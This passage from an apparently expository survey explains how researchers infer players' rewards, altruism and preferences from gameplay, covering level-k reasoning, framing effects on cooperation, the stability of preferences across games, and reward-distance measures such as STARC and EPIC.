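Checking the theorem's condition is hard with real data, so Villin and Dimitrakakis use Bayesian inference over however many groups are available. In their more direct method, they guess the rewards and altruism weights, calculate the resulting equilibrium, and compute how probable the recorded play would be under it. This is slow because every guess requires solving a game. It can also be ambiguous, because some games have more than one quantal response equilibrium, though Villin and Dimitrakakis assume there is only one. For example, if two players each score 1 when they choose the same one of two counters, there are three equilibria whenever β is above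 2.

Their preferred method avoids computing equilibria. It first infers each player's policy from the record, like the two-step methods in economics. For each guess at the rewards, it then measures how far every player's policy is from a noisily rational reply to what the others were doing. A guess becomes less probable as the largest of these gaps grows. Players therefore only need to be near equilibrium, and β can be unknown. The method starts with all altruism weights from −5 to 5 equally likely.

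Villin and Dimitrakakis tested both methods on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, using four simulated players whose true weights they knew. All methods received the same total amount of play, either from one group or split across all four possible groups. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

| Method | Error in λ, one group | Error in λ, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred method | 0.352 | 0.024 |
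| Direct method | 0.059 | 0.040 |

These are squared errors. If random guessing means picking evenly from −5 to 5, the preferred method's typical miss fell from about 2.4 to about 0.6. Its error in the intrinsic rewards fell too, to about a seventh of its earlier value.

The direct method does surprisingly well with a single group, given that the theorem shows one group is not enough to determine λ. However, the theorem allows any rewards, while the methods use a prior that favors rewards of moderate size, and this prior can determine what the gameplay does not. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior nearly flat, the estimates of the intrinsic rewards were no better than guessing. The direct method also took 16 times as long to run with four groups, and it did less well in four-player games.

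A second test used a small simulated kitchen where three chefs worked in pairs. Each chef found something different rewarding: delivering soup, cooking it, or both. All were slightly hostile, with altruism weights (λ) between −0.25 and 0. The preferred method's error in λ was 0.008 with data from all three pairings, compared with 0.076 from one pairing. Both numbers look tiny because they are relative to the error from random guessing, and guesses between −5 and 5 would be far off. On the same reading of "random guessing", an error of 0.008 is a typical miss of about 0.26, as wide as the whole range of the chefs' weights. The method could show that the chefs were close to selfish, but probably not which of them was the most hostile.

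The error in the intrinsic rewards, which matter more for the next experiment, fell from 0.225 to 0.016. In that experiment, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with a program that pursued the inferred rewards with any λ they chose, including generous values that none of the chefs had shown. With rewards inferred from three pairings, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a program that had the true rewards. With rewards that an existing method inferred from one pairing, raising the program's λ didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse. If a program has the wrong rewards for its partner, a higher λ makes it do more of the wrong thing.

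All the players in these tests were simulated, followed the model's own equations, and knew one another's intrinsic rewards from the start. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this last assumption reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, but it fits strangers in an online game poorly, because they would change their behaviour as they learned what the other wanted.

The fixed altruism weight λ may be a bigger problem, because someone who is generous to helpful partners and cold to selfish ones has no single weight. Such a person would treat people differently from group to group, but with λ fixed, the difference could be fitted only as a difference in what the partners want or do. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest a future extension in which altruism depends on the history of play.

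### Changing what the other player faces

An observer who controls one of the players can vary that player's behaviour instead of waiting for the others to meet different partners. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) shows why this may be necessary. In its setting, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower sees it and responds noisily. The leader wants to learn enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy, even if some of the reward remains unknown.

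Their proof uses a game with two actions for each player, such as a choice between two stoves. Suppose the leader uses each stove half the time. The follower may like company, valuing a shared stove at 0.75 and a separate one at 0.25, or may have the opposite preference. Either way, both stoves are worth 0.5 on average, so the follower picks each half the time. If the leader now always uses the left stove, a follower with β = 1 who likes company will choose it 62% of the time, and one with the opposite preference will do so 38% of the time.

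A leader who wants the follower at the left stove should therefore go left in one case and right in the other, and no amount of play under the old policy is enough to tell which case applies. Bergerault and colleagues prove that a similar pair of followers exists for any single policy the leader might keep. They also cite Freihaut and Ramponi's result that sometimes you can't even tell from observed play whether a game is cooperative or competitive.

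Their remedy is for the leader to probe the follower. After each reply, the leader updates its estimate of the follower's reward and picks the policy whose next reply should be most informative. The leader's expected loss from acting on the estimate then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions, so halving it takes four times as many. They prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. In a simulation with rangers as the leader and poachers as the follower, probing roughly matched or beat the alternatives, some of which had the advantage of learning from an already solved equilibrium.

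The guarantee covers only games with a single decision and requires the leader to know β and the relevant features. It also requires an initial exploration phase whose length grows exponentially with β and the size of the follower's rewards. It assumes that the follower responds to each policy without considering later rounds. A human follower who realised what the leader was doing might turn down a good arrangement to get a better one, much as the selfish player in the kitchen gave up an onion to get a favour.

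### How far players think about one another

People may also fall short of equilibrium because they stop reasoning too early. In level-k models, a level-0 player ignores the others' reactions. A level-1 player replies to level-0 opponents, a level-2 player to level-1 opponents, and so on.

In the hiding game with β = 1, a level-0 hider favors the more valuable cupboard, the left one, and hides there 73% of the time. A level-1 seeker expects this and looks left 77% of the time. A level-2 hider expects the seeker to favor the left, so it hides there only 43% of the time. An observer who mistook the level-2 hider for a level-0 one would infer that the right cupboard is worth 0.30 more than the left, when it is actually worth 1 less.

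Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, infer the level and the reward together. For a given guess at the rewards, their method starts with all levels equally likely and updates the probabilities after each move. It then adjusts the rewards to make the recorded moves more probable, averaging over the levels, and repeats. They call the levels "intelligence levels", but a player with a low level may be able to think further. For example, a very clever hider who believes the seeker is naive will also stop reasoning early.

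Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players in Pac-Man and in a game where one car has to merge in front of another. The weights it recovered correlated strongly with the true ones. Because the simulated players reasoned exactly as the method assumes, the researchers treat the comparison with other methods on these players as a sanity check.

Their main evidence comes from recordings of real drivers at a forced merge, with 30 encounters for training and 15 for testing. They compared their method with one that assumes every driver is at level 1, and with one in which each driver responds to the other's actual path as if knowing it in advance. They then used the rewards each method inferred to re-create the test encounters.

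| Method | Average distance from the real paths | Correct on who yields |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Other driver's path known in advance | 24.02 | 60% |

Fifteen encounters is a small sample, but the differences are large. The assumed depth of reasoning also changed what the drivers seemed to want. When the observer inferred the drivers' levels of reasoning, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with right of way cared mainly about progress and comfort. When the observer assumed that everyone was at level 1, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort.

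Tian and colleagues find the first picture more believable, because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to the other driver. They could do this because they are confident the other driver will brake, rather than because they care little about crashing. The method can separate these two explanations only if its levels describe that confidence correctly.

Depth-of-reasoning models and equilibrium models are closely related. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, studies a version of quantal response in which players differ in how reliably they pick the better action and underestimate how reliably others do. The cognitive hierarchy, a well-known depth-of-reasoning model, is a special case of this version. An observer can therefore treat shallow reasoning as a mistaken belief about other people, which affects the inferred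 reward in the same way as any other mistaken belief.

Tian and colleagues also assumed that each driver stays at one level throughout an encounter. In the traffic data, they noticed what looked like a short contest at the start, in which both drivers tried to out-think each other before one gave way.

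## Telling stable preferences from reactions to the situation

An observer who correctly accounts for a player's mistakes, beliefs and responses to other people learns what the player wanted during the game, but the player may want something else the next day. They may have passed onions because the game's title mentioned teamwork, because the points were worth nothing, or because they were playing the role of a helpful chef. How much this matters depends on how the reward function is used. If it guides a bot that fills in for an absent player, it only has to hold in that game. If it supports a claim that someone is altruistic, it has to hold outside the game too.

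### What a stable preference has to predict

A preference is stable to the extent that it predicts the same person's choices at another time, in another task, when the same task is described differently, and outside the game. It can predict choices under some of these conditions but not others. For example, a player might value passing onions in the game just as much three months later, but still refuse to lend a stranger a phone outside it.

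A player's preference is stable if the reward stays the same, even when their behaviour changes a lot. Suppose the designer lowers the value of a cooked onion. A player who then shares more often, as the noisy-rationality formula predicts, has kept the same preference. A player who shares exactly as often as before has either changed their preference or was acting out of habit.

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses "values" only for guiding principles that hold across situations, and "goals" for the concrete ends people pursue in a particular task. A goal may serve several values, and an observer can't necessarily infer those values from the goal. In the paper's example, a digital assistant answers a teacher's email. The teacher values consistency and has refused requests for thesis extensions before, so the assistant refuses a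 student with a family emergency. The teacher would have granted the extension, because in a case that serious, care for the student outweighs consistency. The earlier refusals were good evidence of how the teacher handles ordinary requests, but none had required the teacher to weigh consistency against a real emergency. A record of play likewise lacks evidence of how a player would choose between two things they value if the game never forced that choice.

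### Choosing to help and having the chance

Before comparing a player across situations, an observer has to separate the player's tendency, meaning what they choose when there is a choice, from their opportunity, meaning how often the game offers one. Suppose Dina's partner is usually waiting at the counter, while Emil's partner is usually at the far end of the kitchen:

| | Chances to share | Onions shared | Rate of sharing | Inferred worth of passing (w) |
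|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 60 | 15 | 25% | −0.10 |
| Emil | 10 | 6 | 60% | 1.41 |

Dina shared more than twice as many onions, so a ranking by raw counts would make her the more generous player. The last column, which assumes that β is 1 and cooking is worth 1, reverses that ranking. Ten chances is a small sample, but a player with Dina's rate would share on six or more of them only about 2% of the time.

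The noisy-rationality formula automatically accounts for whether the player could share, because it compares each action with the others available in the same state. This works only if the observer's description of the state shows when sharing was possible. If the description leaves out whether the counter was already full, every moment when the player had nowhere to put an onion counts as a refusal to share.

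In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) made this distinction when analysing more than 100,000 games of Bleeding Edge, in which two teams of four fight over power cells. For each type of behaviour, they defined one condition for when a player could do it and another for when the player had done it. For example, a player counted as able to run from a healthy enemy when the nearest enemy was within 2,100 distance units and had more than half its health. The player counted as running if they moved away while the enemy was still within 3,500 units. The researchers then calculated how often players attacked and how often they ran when they could do either.

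They did this for 123 people who had played the same character, Daemon, at least three times. Everyone ran more often than they attacked, but some players were much more willing to fight than others, and the players' scores didn't explain the pattern.

The comparison between players is more trustworthy than the finding that everyone prefers to run. Running only requires moving away, while at least one of the attacks counted only if the player did damage or got credit for a kill, so clumsy fighters would look timid. Players also partly control which choices they face. The chance to make that same attack existed only while the character was already moving towards the enemy. Someone who hates fighting, or who hates refusing requests for onions, can avoid facing the choice, and their rate of saying yes would then be based on the few occasions they failed to avoid. The remedy is to treat walking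 to the counter as a choice too, as the two-step kitchen does.

Sharma and colleagues averaged each player's games together, so their map of players shows that people differed, but not whether someone who fought a lot in one match also did so in the next.

### One game under two names

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The name of the game*, had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli pilots play several rounds of it. The rules were the same for everyone, but half the players heard it called the Community Game and half heard a name that suggested the stock market.

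*Paper - The name of the game* (2012), a reader's blog summary of the study, reports that first-round cooperation was about 30 to 40 percentage points higher under the community name. People who knew the players, such as the pilots' instructors, had rated each one as likely to cooperate or defect, but their ratings didn't predict which players cooperated. The raters also expected the name to change cooperation by only 15 to 20 points.

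The raters' failure has more ordinary explanations than the one often given, that people lack stable character. An instructor may know how a pilot flies but not how the pilot treats a stranger when little is at stake, and a single first move is a very small sample of anyone's behavior. The effect of the name is harder to dismiss, and what an observer can infer from it about preferences depends on how the name influences behavior.

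A name could make people want to cooperate, or it could change what they expect from their partner. Suppose cooperating is worth 4q − 2 more to a player than defecting, where q is the chance they give their partner of cooperating too. This player likes mutual cooperation and hates being taken advantage of. If the community name raises q to 70% and the stock-market name lowers it to 40%, then with β = 1 the player cooperates 69% of the time under the first name and 40% under the second, with the same reward function throughout. A player whose desire to cooperate changed with the name could produce the same two figures. The explanations come apart once the player knows that the partner has already cooperated:

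| What the name changes | Partner's move unknown: community / market | Partner has cooperated: community / market |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | 69% / 40% | 88% / 88% |
| The desire to cooperate | 69% / 40% | 69% / 40% |

In experiments of this kind, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012, *Social framing effects*) found the usual effect of the game's name when both players chose at once. The effect vanished when only one player controlled their own action, and also when the players moved in turn. Both results favour an explanation based on expectations. The name seems to help players guess what the other will do, and those who match the behaviour they expect then act on that guess.

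*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found the opposite effect in a repeated game, with higher contributions under the name "Wall Street" than under "Community". That difference also disappeared after controlling for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. Reported expectations are weaker evidence than Ellingsen and colleagues' design, since people may adjust what they report to justify what they did. But the reversal suggests that a game's name does not always affect kindness in the same way.

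If a game's name affects play by changing what players expect, their preferences may be stable, and the observer's mistake is to leave out those expectations. But the Maasai experiment that Oliveira and colleagues cite as a caution doesn't fit this explanation, because the men who moved second also changed their behaviour.

In a trust game, the first player can give some of his money to the second, the experimenter triples the gift, and the second player returns as much as he likes. In *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, Cronk (2007) had 50 pairs play it in north central Kenya, with a stake of about a day's wage for each man. For half of the pairs, he added one sentence to the instructions, "This is an osotua game." Osotua is a lasting bond in which partners ask only for what they need and give only what the other needs.

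| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of his stake the first player gave | 38.0% | 30.8% |
| Share of his money the second player returned | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Amount the first player expected back (shillings) | 90 | 64 |

Across both players, the share of available money that men gave fell from 35.3% to 28.2%. With only 25 pairs in each condition, some of the separate differences could be due to chance. Cronk also assigned men by order of arrival instead of drawing lots, although the two groups were nearly identical in age and number of wives.

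Mentioning a sacred bond probably brought a norm of restraint into a game where nobody had asked for anything. An observer who read the transfers as altruism would instead conclude that it made these men less generous. Without the sentence mentioning the bond, first players who gave more expected more back, as investors would. With it, second players tended to return more to those who had given less. Second players had already seen the first player's move, so they didn't have to guess it. The sentence may have changed their guess about what the first player hoped for, or it may have changed their reward by changing what they themselves thought was a proper gift.

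### From the laboratory to the street

Leaving the laboratory changes much more about the situation than changing a name does. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) compared how the same people behaved in several laboratory games, how they behaved in situations outside the laboratory, and how they said they had behaved in the past. It found no significant correlation between behaviour in the games and behaviour in the field. The 2019 version also reviewed earlier research, in which only 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field were statistically significant and the average correlation was 0.14. At that size, behaviour in the games accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour elsewhere.

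Such a low figure doesn't rule out a stable preference, because a single action is a poor measure of a preference. Someone may refuse to help a stranger because they are late for a train. If many kinds of helping correlated with one another at only 0.14, then by the standard formula for averages, a person's total over twenty of them would still correlate at 0.77 with their total over another twenty.

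Gameplay can supply many observations of a person, but repeated rounds of one game all come from the same situation. Over twenty rounds in one virtual kitchen, slips of the finger average out, but the effects of the kitchen's name, stakes and anonymous partner don't, because these are present in every round. A longer record of the same game therefore makes the observer more certain of how the person plays it, but hardly more certain of what they would do outside it.

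### Cautious gamblers in a risky race

Attitude to risk should transfer between tasks more easily than kindness, since it doesn't depend on the partner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with participants recruited online. Each participant first chose among real-money gambles ranging from cautious to bold, then played as a company racing a rival to develop a technology.

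In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The leader won a prize of 100, or the players split it if they were tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

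The paid gambles didn't predict play in the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015 between the gamble people chose and how often they played Unsafe (p = 0.79, 341 people). Average Unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% from the most cautious gamblers to the boldest. The rival's last move mattered more. In Fernández Domingos and Han's fullest model, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had just done so. Players who were ahead were also less likely to play Unsafe, at least when both had just played Safe. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, after the researchers' preregistered predictions failed.

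The payoffs in the race suggest that people may still have a stable attitude to risk and be reacting to the situation. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player who always plays Safe against a rival who does the same ties and collects 59. Playing Unsafe just once wins outright and raises the total to 110, with a chance of a setback of 0.9/9, or 10%, even in the riskiest version. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who stays Safe loses and collects 5.4, and the only way to draw level is to play Unsafe in every round. With a maximum risk of 60%, that gives a 40% chance of collecting 68.

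A moderately cautious person could sensibly play Unsafe in one round out of nine against the first rival and in all nine against the second, with the same attitude to risk in both races. The overall rate of Unsafe play is therefore a poor measure of that attitude. The gamble task is also a rough measure, because each person made only one choice. A better test would infer each player's attitude to risk from their play given the full state of the race, including the gap and the rival's behaviour, and compare it with their choice in the gamble task.

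The situation didn't predict very much either. Pham and colleagues trained a model to predict each choice from both players' last moves, the gap between them, the level of risk and the round. When they weighted Safe and Unsafe choices equally, the model was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that people whose races followed different patterns had tended to choose different gambles (p = 0.001), so the gamble task may be related to how people play but not to how often they take the risk.

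### The same people in several games

The best evidence for stable preferences comes from studies that record many choices by each person in simple tasks. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, asked people to choose more than a hundred times between ways of dividing money with someone else, then to repeat the task three months later. They applied a noisy-choice formula like the one used here to infer how much each person valued the other's money.

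People fell into three types. Roughly 40% put a large weight on the other person's money, about half put a smaller positive weight on it, and the remaining tenth disliked being behind so much that they would pay to reduce the other's share. Nearly everyone clearly belonged to one type and stayed in it. A person's type also helped predict their behaviour in further games, and fitting separate weights to each person added little to those predictions.

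All three types valued the other's money more when they were ahead than when they were behind. A single altruism weight λ would therefore have described none of them well, and an observer who saw the same person once when they were ahead and once when they were behind might have called them inconsistent. The stable preference, which lasted for three months, was a rule for how the weight depends on the situation. The study provides strong evidence of stability over time and reasonably good evidence of stability across tasks, but all of those tasks were anonymous divisions of money, so it leaves the last two tests of stability open.

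Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) found less encouraging results in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*. They compared six moves that the same people made across four games, and tested whether a dislike of unequal outcomes could explain them all. That explanation predicted the group's behaviour quite well but individuals' behaviour badly. For example, if 30% of people share in each of two games, a forecast of 30% is right both times, even if mostly different people share in each. Likewise, the group reward functions in the cooking-game study could transfer without describing any particular player. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of moves, the strongest was between people's moves when going first and when going second in the same game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players take turns.

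A player's preference sometimes doesn't show in how they play a particular game. In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand measured people's generosity by how much money they gave away in a dictator game, where the recipient has no say, and then had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Generous people cooperated more when the payoffs were too poor for self-interest to sustain cooperation. When returning favours was profitable, generosity didn't predict who cooperated, since selfish players also had a reason to cooperate. An observer trying to infer a stable preference should therefore look at games where nothing else would produce the behaviour.

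### Roles, styles and goals that players invent

These experiments all treat a game as a small model of life, but people also play to do things they wouldn't do elsewhere. Someone who robs every house in a role-playing game has shown how they like to play a thief. One check is to watch the same person in different roles. Sharma and colleagues held the role fixed by studying one character. If their aggressive players remained relatively aggressive with a character whose job is to support the team, the role could not fully explain their aggression.

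Players also make up their own goals. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), by Davidson and colleagues, collected single-player games that people had invented, along with their scoring rules. It represents each goal as a short program that takes a record of someone's behaviour and returns a score. A program can combine conditions and require them to be met in a certain order, which a weighted sum of features of the current state can't do.

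Suppose a bored chef decides to lay an onion on every square of the counter, from left to right, without going back, and the partner takes a few. An observer whose only features are "soup" and "partner gets an onion" would infer that the chef is very generous. To find the real goal, the observer would have to think of including in the state which squares the chef filled and when.

Even an observer who correctly identified the row of onions as the chef's goal would have learned only what the chef wanted that afternoon. The goal was the chef's latent reward for as long as it lasted. If anything carries over to the next game, it is probably the chef's liking for self-made challenges, which an observer could detect only by watching the chef invent a different challenge in each of several games.

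A player's style can last much longer than their goals, and it is easy to mistake for a preference. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) measures style by grouping similar game states and comparing how players act in them, which largely removes differences in opportunity. Lin regards style as reflecting a player's beliefs, values and intentions, which is plausible but broad. In the terms used here, a style describes the policy, and a preference is one possible reason for it. A player who always walks clockwise round the kitchen in a cooking game may have learned the route in the first minute and never reconsidered it. A player who keeps well away from enemies may have slow reactions.

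Recognising a player's style a year later doesn't prove that the player has a lasting preference, because habits and reflexes last too. Habits and preferences respond differently when an option takes more effort. If the designer makes the clockwise route twice as long, a player who takes it out of habit may carry on for a while and then switch for good, while one who enjoys the view along the route will still take it now and then.

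### Putting the situation into the reward

A more radical reply to this evidence is that no hidden, context-free preference exists for the observer to find. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, that all of these layers change, and that people partly construct their preferences as they act. They draw on decades of experiments showing that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. People's preferences between the same options can also depend on whether they choose one or put a price on each. After choosing, they often come to like the chosen option more, mainly when they had no firm preference beforehand.

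If that is right, the reward function should include the context, so that a player can value passing an onion to a helpful partner differently from passing one to a selfish partner. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's study supports this view, because no reward function that ignored who was ahead would have fitted the participants' choices. The treatment example is less convincing, because many people who see both descriptions side by side would call their own reversal a mistake. That reversal should therefore be attributed to the planner rather than the reward function.

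Letting the reward depend on context can also hide the true explanation. Suppose an observer assumed that players had a different taste for cooperation in the Community Game than in the stock-market version. That assumption would fit how people play the ordinary game perfectly, but it would wrongly predict that the gap in cooperation remains when players move in turn, where Ellingsen and colleagues found none.

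Letting a reward depend on context also requires more data. Suppose a reward has five weights, like the World of Warcraft model, and the observer wants them to depend on five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the game pays money and whether the partner has just helped. Those facts make 32 possible contexts, and a separate set of weights for each means estimating 160 numbers. If each fact shifts each weight by a fixed amount regardless of the other facts, 30 numbers are enough, but the observer then has to assume that playing for money changes the weights by the same amount with friends as with strangers. For comparison, the cooking-game study had about ten onion runs per player.

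Poor transfer is a more serious problem. Fitting separate weights to each recorded context provides no information about other contexts. In the limit, such a reward only restates the recorded play, much as the log-policy reward does, and loses the advantage over imitation that made reward inference worthwhile.

A compromise is to assume that each player has an average weight and that each game shifts their weight away from it. If the averages vary between players as much as one player's weight varies between games, then players' weights in one game correlate at only 0.5 with their weights in a new one. Even knowing the weights in the first game exactly, which more rounds of that game could at best provide, would not raise the correlation above 0.5. Observing players in four games raises it to 0.63, and in unlimited games to 0.71. An observer with time for a hundred rounds per player would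 therefore do better to spread them over several games than to record them all in one.

The observer can go beyond that ceiling only by identifying what in each game pulls people away from their average, and it has to be something other games share. Being ahead or behind is one example, since it occurs in almost any game with a score. The word "osotua", by contrast, would not pull players away from their average if they had never heard it.

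## How an inferred reward function is checked

An inferred reward function needs checking no matter how many games it was inferred from. Nobody knows a human player's true reward, so researchers rely on indirect checks, each of which misses some errors. How much checking is enough depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred reward has to match the player's real preferences if it is used to understand the player, but not if it is used only for imitation.

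### Fitting the record and predicting the rest

The weakest check is whether the inferred reward reproduces the recorded play. Zambetta, Luo and colleagues used this check in *Learning a Super Mario Controller from Examples of Human Play* (2014). They recorded the best of three volunteers playing a version of the platform game, and described each moment by a five-by-five grid of squares around Mario and 20 features, such as the position of the nearest enemy. They then used Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method to adjust the reward weights until the resulting policy had nearly the same feature counts as the volunteer. The policy's count for stomping on enemies was 9.42, against the volunteer's 9.35, and its count for jumping was 1.75, against 1.74.

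The close match held only in a simplified model of the game, which the researchers had built from the recorded moves. In the actual game, the controller never picked up a flower and collected fewer coins than the expert, although its expected coin count had been higher. The researchers suggest that the grid was too small to show many of the items a person could see, and that the expert's record contained too few examples of rare events.

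A poor fit shows that something is wrong with the features, the assumed planner or the calculation, but a good fit is much less informative. For example, the inferred weight on moving right was slightly negative, even though Mario has to move right to finish a level and the expert did so constantly. Tucker and colleagues add that Abbeel and Ng's method guarantees a policy as good as the expert's only in the original game.

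Predicting held-out play is a somewhat better check. The observer infers the reward from part of the record and uses it to predict the rest. This exposes a reward that merely fits accidents in the first part, but it does not detect errors that recur in both parts.

Suppose a player passes 378 of 1,000 onions to a partner who picks up every one. With β = 1 and cooking worth 1, passing is worth 0.5. One observer concludes that the player values the partner having an onion at 0.5, and another that the player values putting an onion on the counter at 0.5, whoever gets it. Both fit their reward to 800 of the choices and test it on the other 200. The partner picks up every passed onion in those 200 choices too, so both observers predict a 38% passing rate and get the same score. At least one of them is wrong, but neither observer's test shows which.

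Repeated mistakes cause the same problem. Zambetta and colleagues describe a player who runs into a wall ten times before jumping over it, which could lead the controller to infer that the player prefers running into walls. If the player also repeats this mistake in the held-out rounds, the wrong inference will improve the prediction.

An observer can make this check harder to pass by holding out a whole level, partner or day instead of randomly chosen rounds. Even then, a method can score well without the correct reward. In the road-crossing study by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, direct imitation predicted play on new layouts better than any method that inferred a reward.

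### Players whose preferences are known

With simulated players, researchers can compare the inferred reward with the true one. The errors reported for the simulated chefs in the section on other players came from a test like this. Such tests can reveal programming errors, too little data, and features whose effects can't be told apart from the play. Their main weakness is that the simulated players usually choose by the same formula that the inference assumes, as in the grid-world test of Bayesian IRL.

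Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Asking*, avoided this by testing a language model that had no information about how the players worked. They wrote bots for a shooting game and gave each one four traits: skill at dodging, eagerness to collect pickups, aggression, and willingness to use special abilities. Inferring these traits is similar to inferring a reward function, although they aren't a full reward function and dodging is an ability rather than a preference. Every two seconds, a bot drew a random number between 0 and 1 and became willing to chase pickups if the number was below its collecting trait. The language model then estimated the four traits from a written log of each session.

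Before using a trait, the researchers checked that changing it had a steady effect on the behaviour it was meant to control, had little effect on the behaviour linked to the other traits, and made more difference than chance variation between runs. They set the thresholds before seeing the language model's answers. They describe the measured behaviours as independent of the trait definitions, but this seems too strong. For instance, aggression directly controls how closely the ship presses up to enemies, and they checked it by measuring how far forward the ship flew.

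In 90 test sessions, the average correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the bots was 0.70 for the better of two language models. A statistical model trained on 210 sessions with known traits reached 0.77. Collecting was the hardest trait to estimate, with a correlation of only 0.43 for the language model. In the standard level, most pickups came from destroyed enemies, so a bot that rarely fought had few chances to show whether it liked collecting. When Lu and colleagues built a level with plenty of pickups, the correlation rose to 0.92. The low correlation was therefore caused by the level's design, a problem a researcher would want to find before recruiting people.

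They also tested whether the estimated traits were useful by generating levels meant to be suitably difficult for five bots. Each level was based on the bot's true traits, the language model's estimates or a deliberately mismatched profile. The bots survived four of the five levels with the true traits, four with the estimates and none with the mismatched profile. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact numbers mean little, but the mismatched profile is a good control because without it the researchers couldn't have told whether the right profile mattered or whether any adjustment would have helped.

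Recovering simulated players' rewards perfectly wouldn't show that real people behave like them. Researchers can partly address this by also testing the method on simulated players that break its assumptions, such as players who miss half of their partner's requests or plan only one move ahead, and measuring how wrong the inferred rewards become.

### The distance between two reward functions

When the true reward is known, the observer needs a way to measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because potential shaping can make two equivalent rewards look very different. Doubling every reward also changes the numbers without changing which policies are best.

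Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this by standardising the rewards before comparing them. STARC is short for "standardised reward comparison", and it covers a family of measures. One of them starts by computing

c(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the total reward that a player choosing at random would expect from state s onwards. This removes the effects of both shaping and S′-redistribution. The next step divides all the values of c by the square root of the sum of their squares, which removes the scale. The distance between two rewards is then the ordinary straight-line distance between the resulting lists of numbers. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for exact opposites.

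The two-step kitchen is small enough to do this calculation by hand. Under the original reward, a player who acts at random expects (2.08 + 0)/2 = 1.04 at the counter and (2.40 + 1.04)/2 = 1.72 at the pot. At the pot, the standardised value of cooking is 2.40 − 1.72 = 0.68, and that of walking is 0 + 1.04 − 1.72 = −0.68. The table compares the original reward with the shaped version from the section on identifiability and with a reward for a player who cares only about soup.

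| | Original | Shaped | Soup only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for cooking | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Reward for walking | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for passing | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Reward for leaving the onion | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| c for cooking | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| c for walking | −0.68 | −0.68 | −1.20 |
| c for passing | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0 |
| c for leaving the onion | −1.04 | −1.04 | 0 |
| Distance from the original | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

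The shaped reward is at distance 0 from the original even though three of its four numbers differ, while the soup-only reward differs in one number and is almost halfway to being the original's opposite.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that someone who follows one reward can't lose much as measured by the other, while a large distance means that the worst-case loss is large. These guarantees hold only for the game whose transition rule was used to calculate the distance. To find out whether a reward will transfer to a new game, the observer has to recompute the distance with that game's rule.

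*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier measure, the "equivalent-policy invariant comparison" (EPIC), which doesn't depend on the transition rule. EPIC removes shaping by averaging the reward over a chosen spread of states and actions, then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. EPIC can count moves that are impossible in the current game but might be possible in the next one. In one small grid, two rewards had an EPIC distance of 0.27 even though they led to the same best route when every step went as planned. The best routes differ if the player might slip, because one reward heavily penalizes falling off a cliff.

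EPIC can miss an error if the chosen moves don't reach the place where the error lies. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 on moves from an expert who never went near the spot, and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random moves.

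Covering more moves can cause errors when the reward comes from a neural network, because the network's output may be inaccurate on moves unlike any in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates the network on such moves. Human play usually covers only a small part of a game, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compute distances between reward functions when the data contain few kinds of move.

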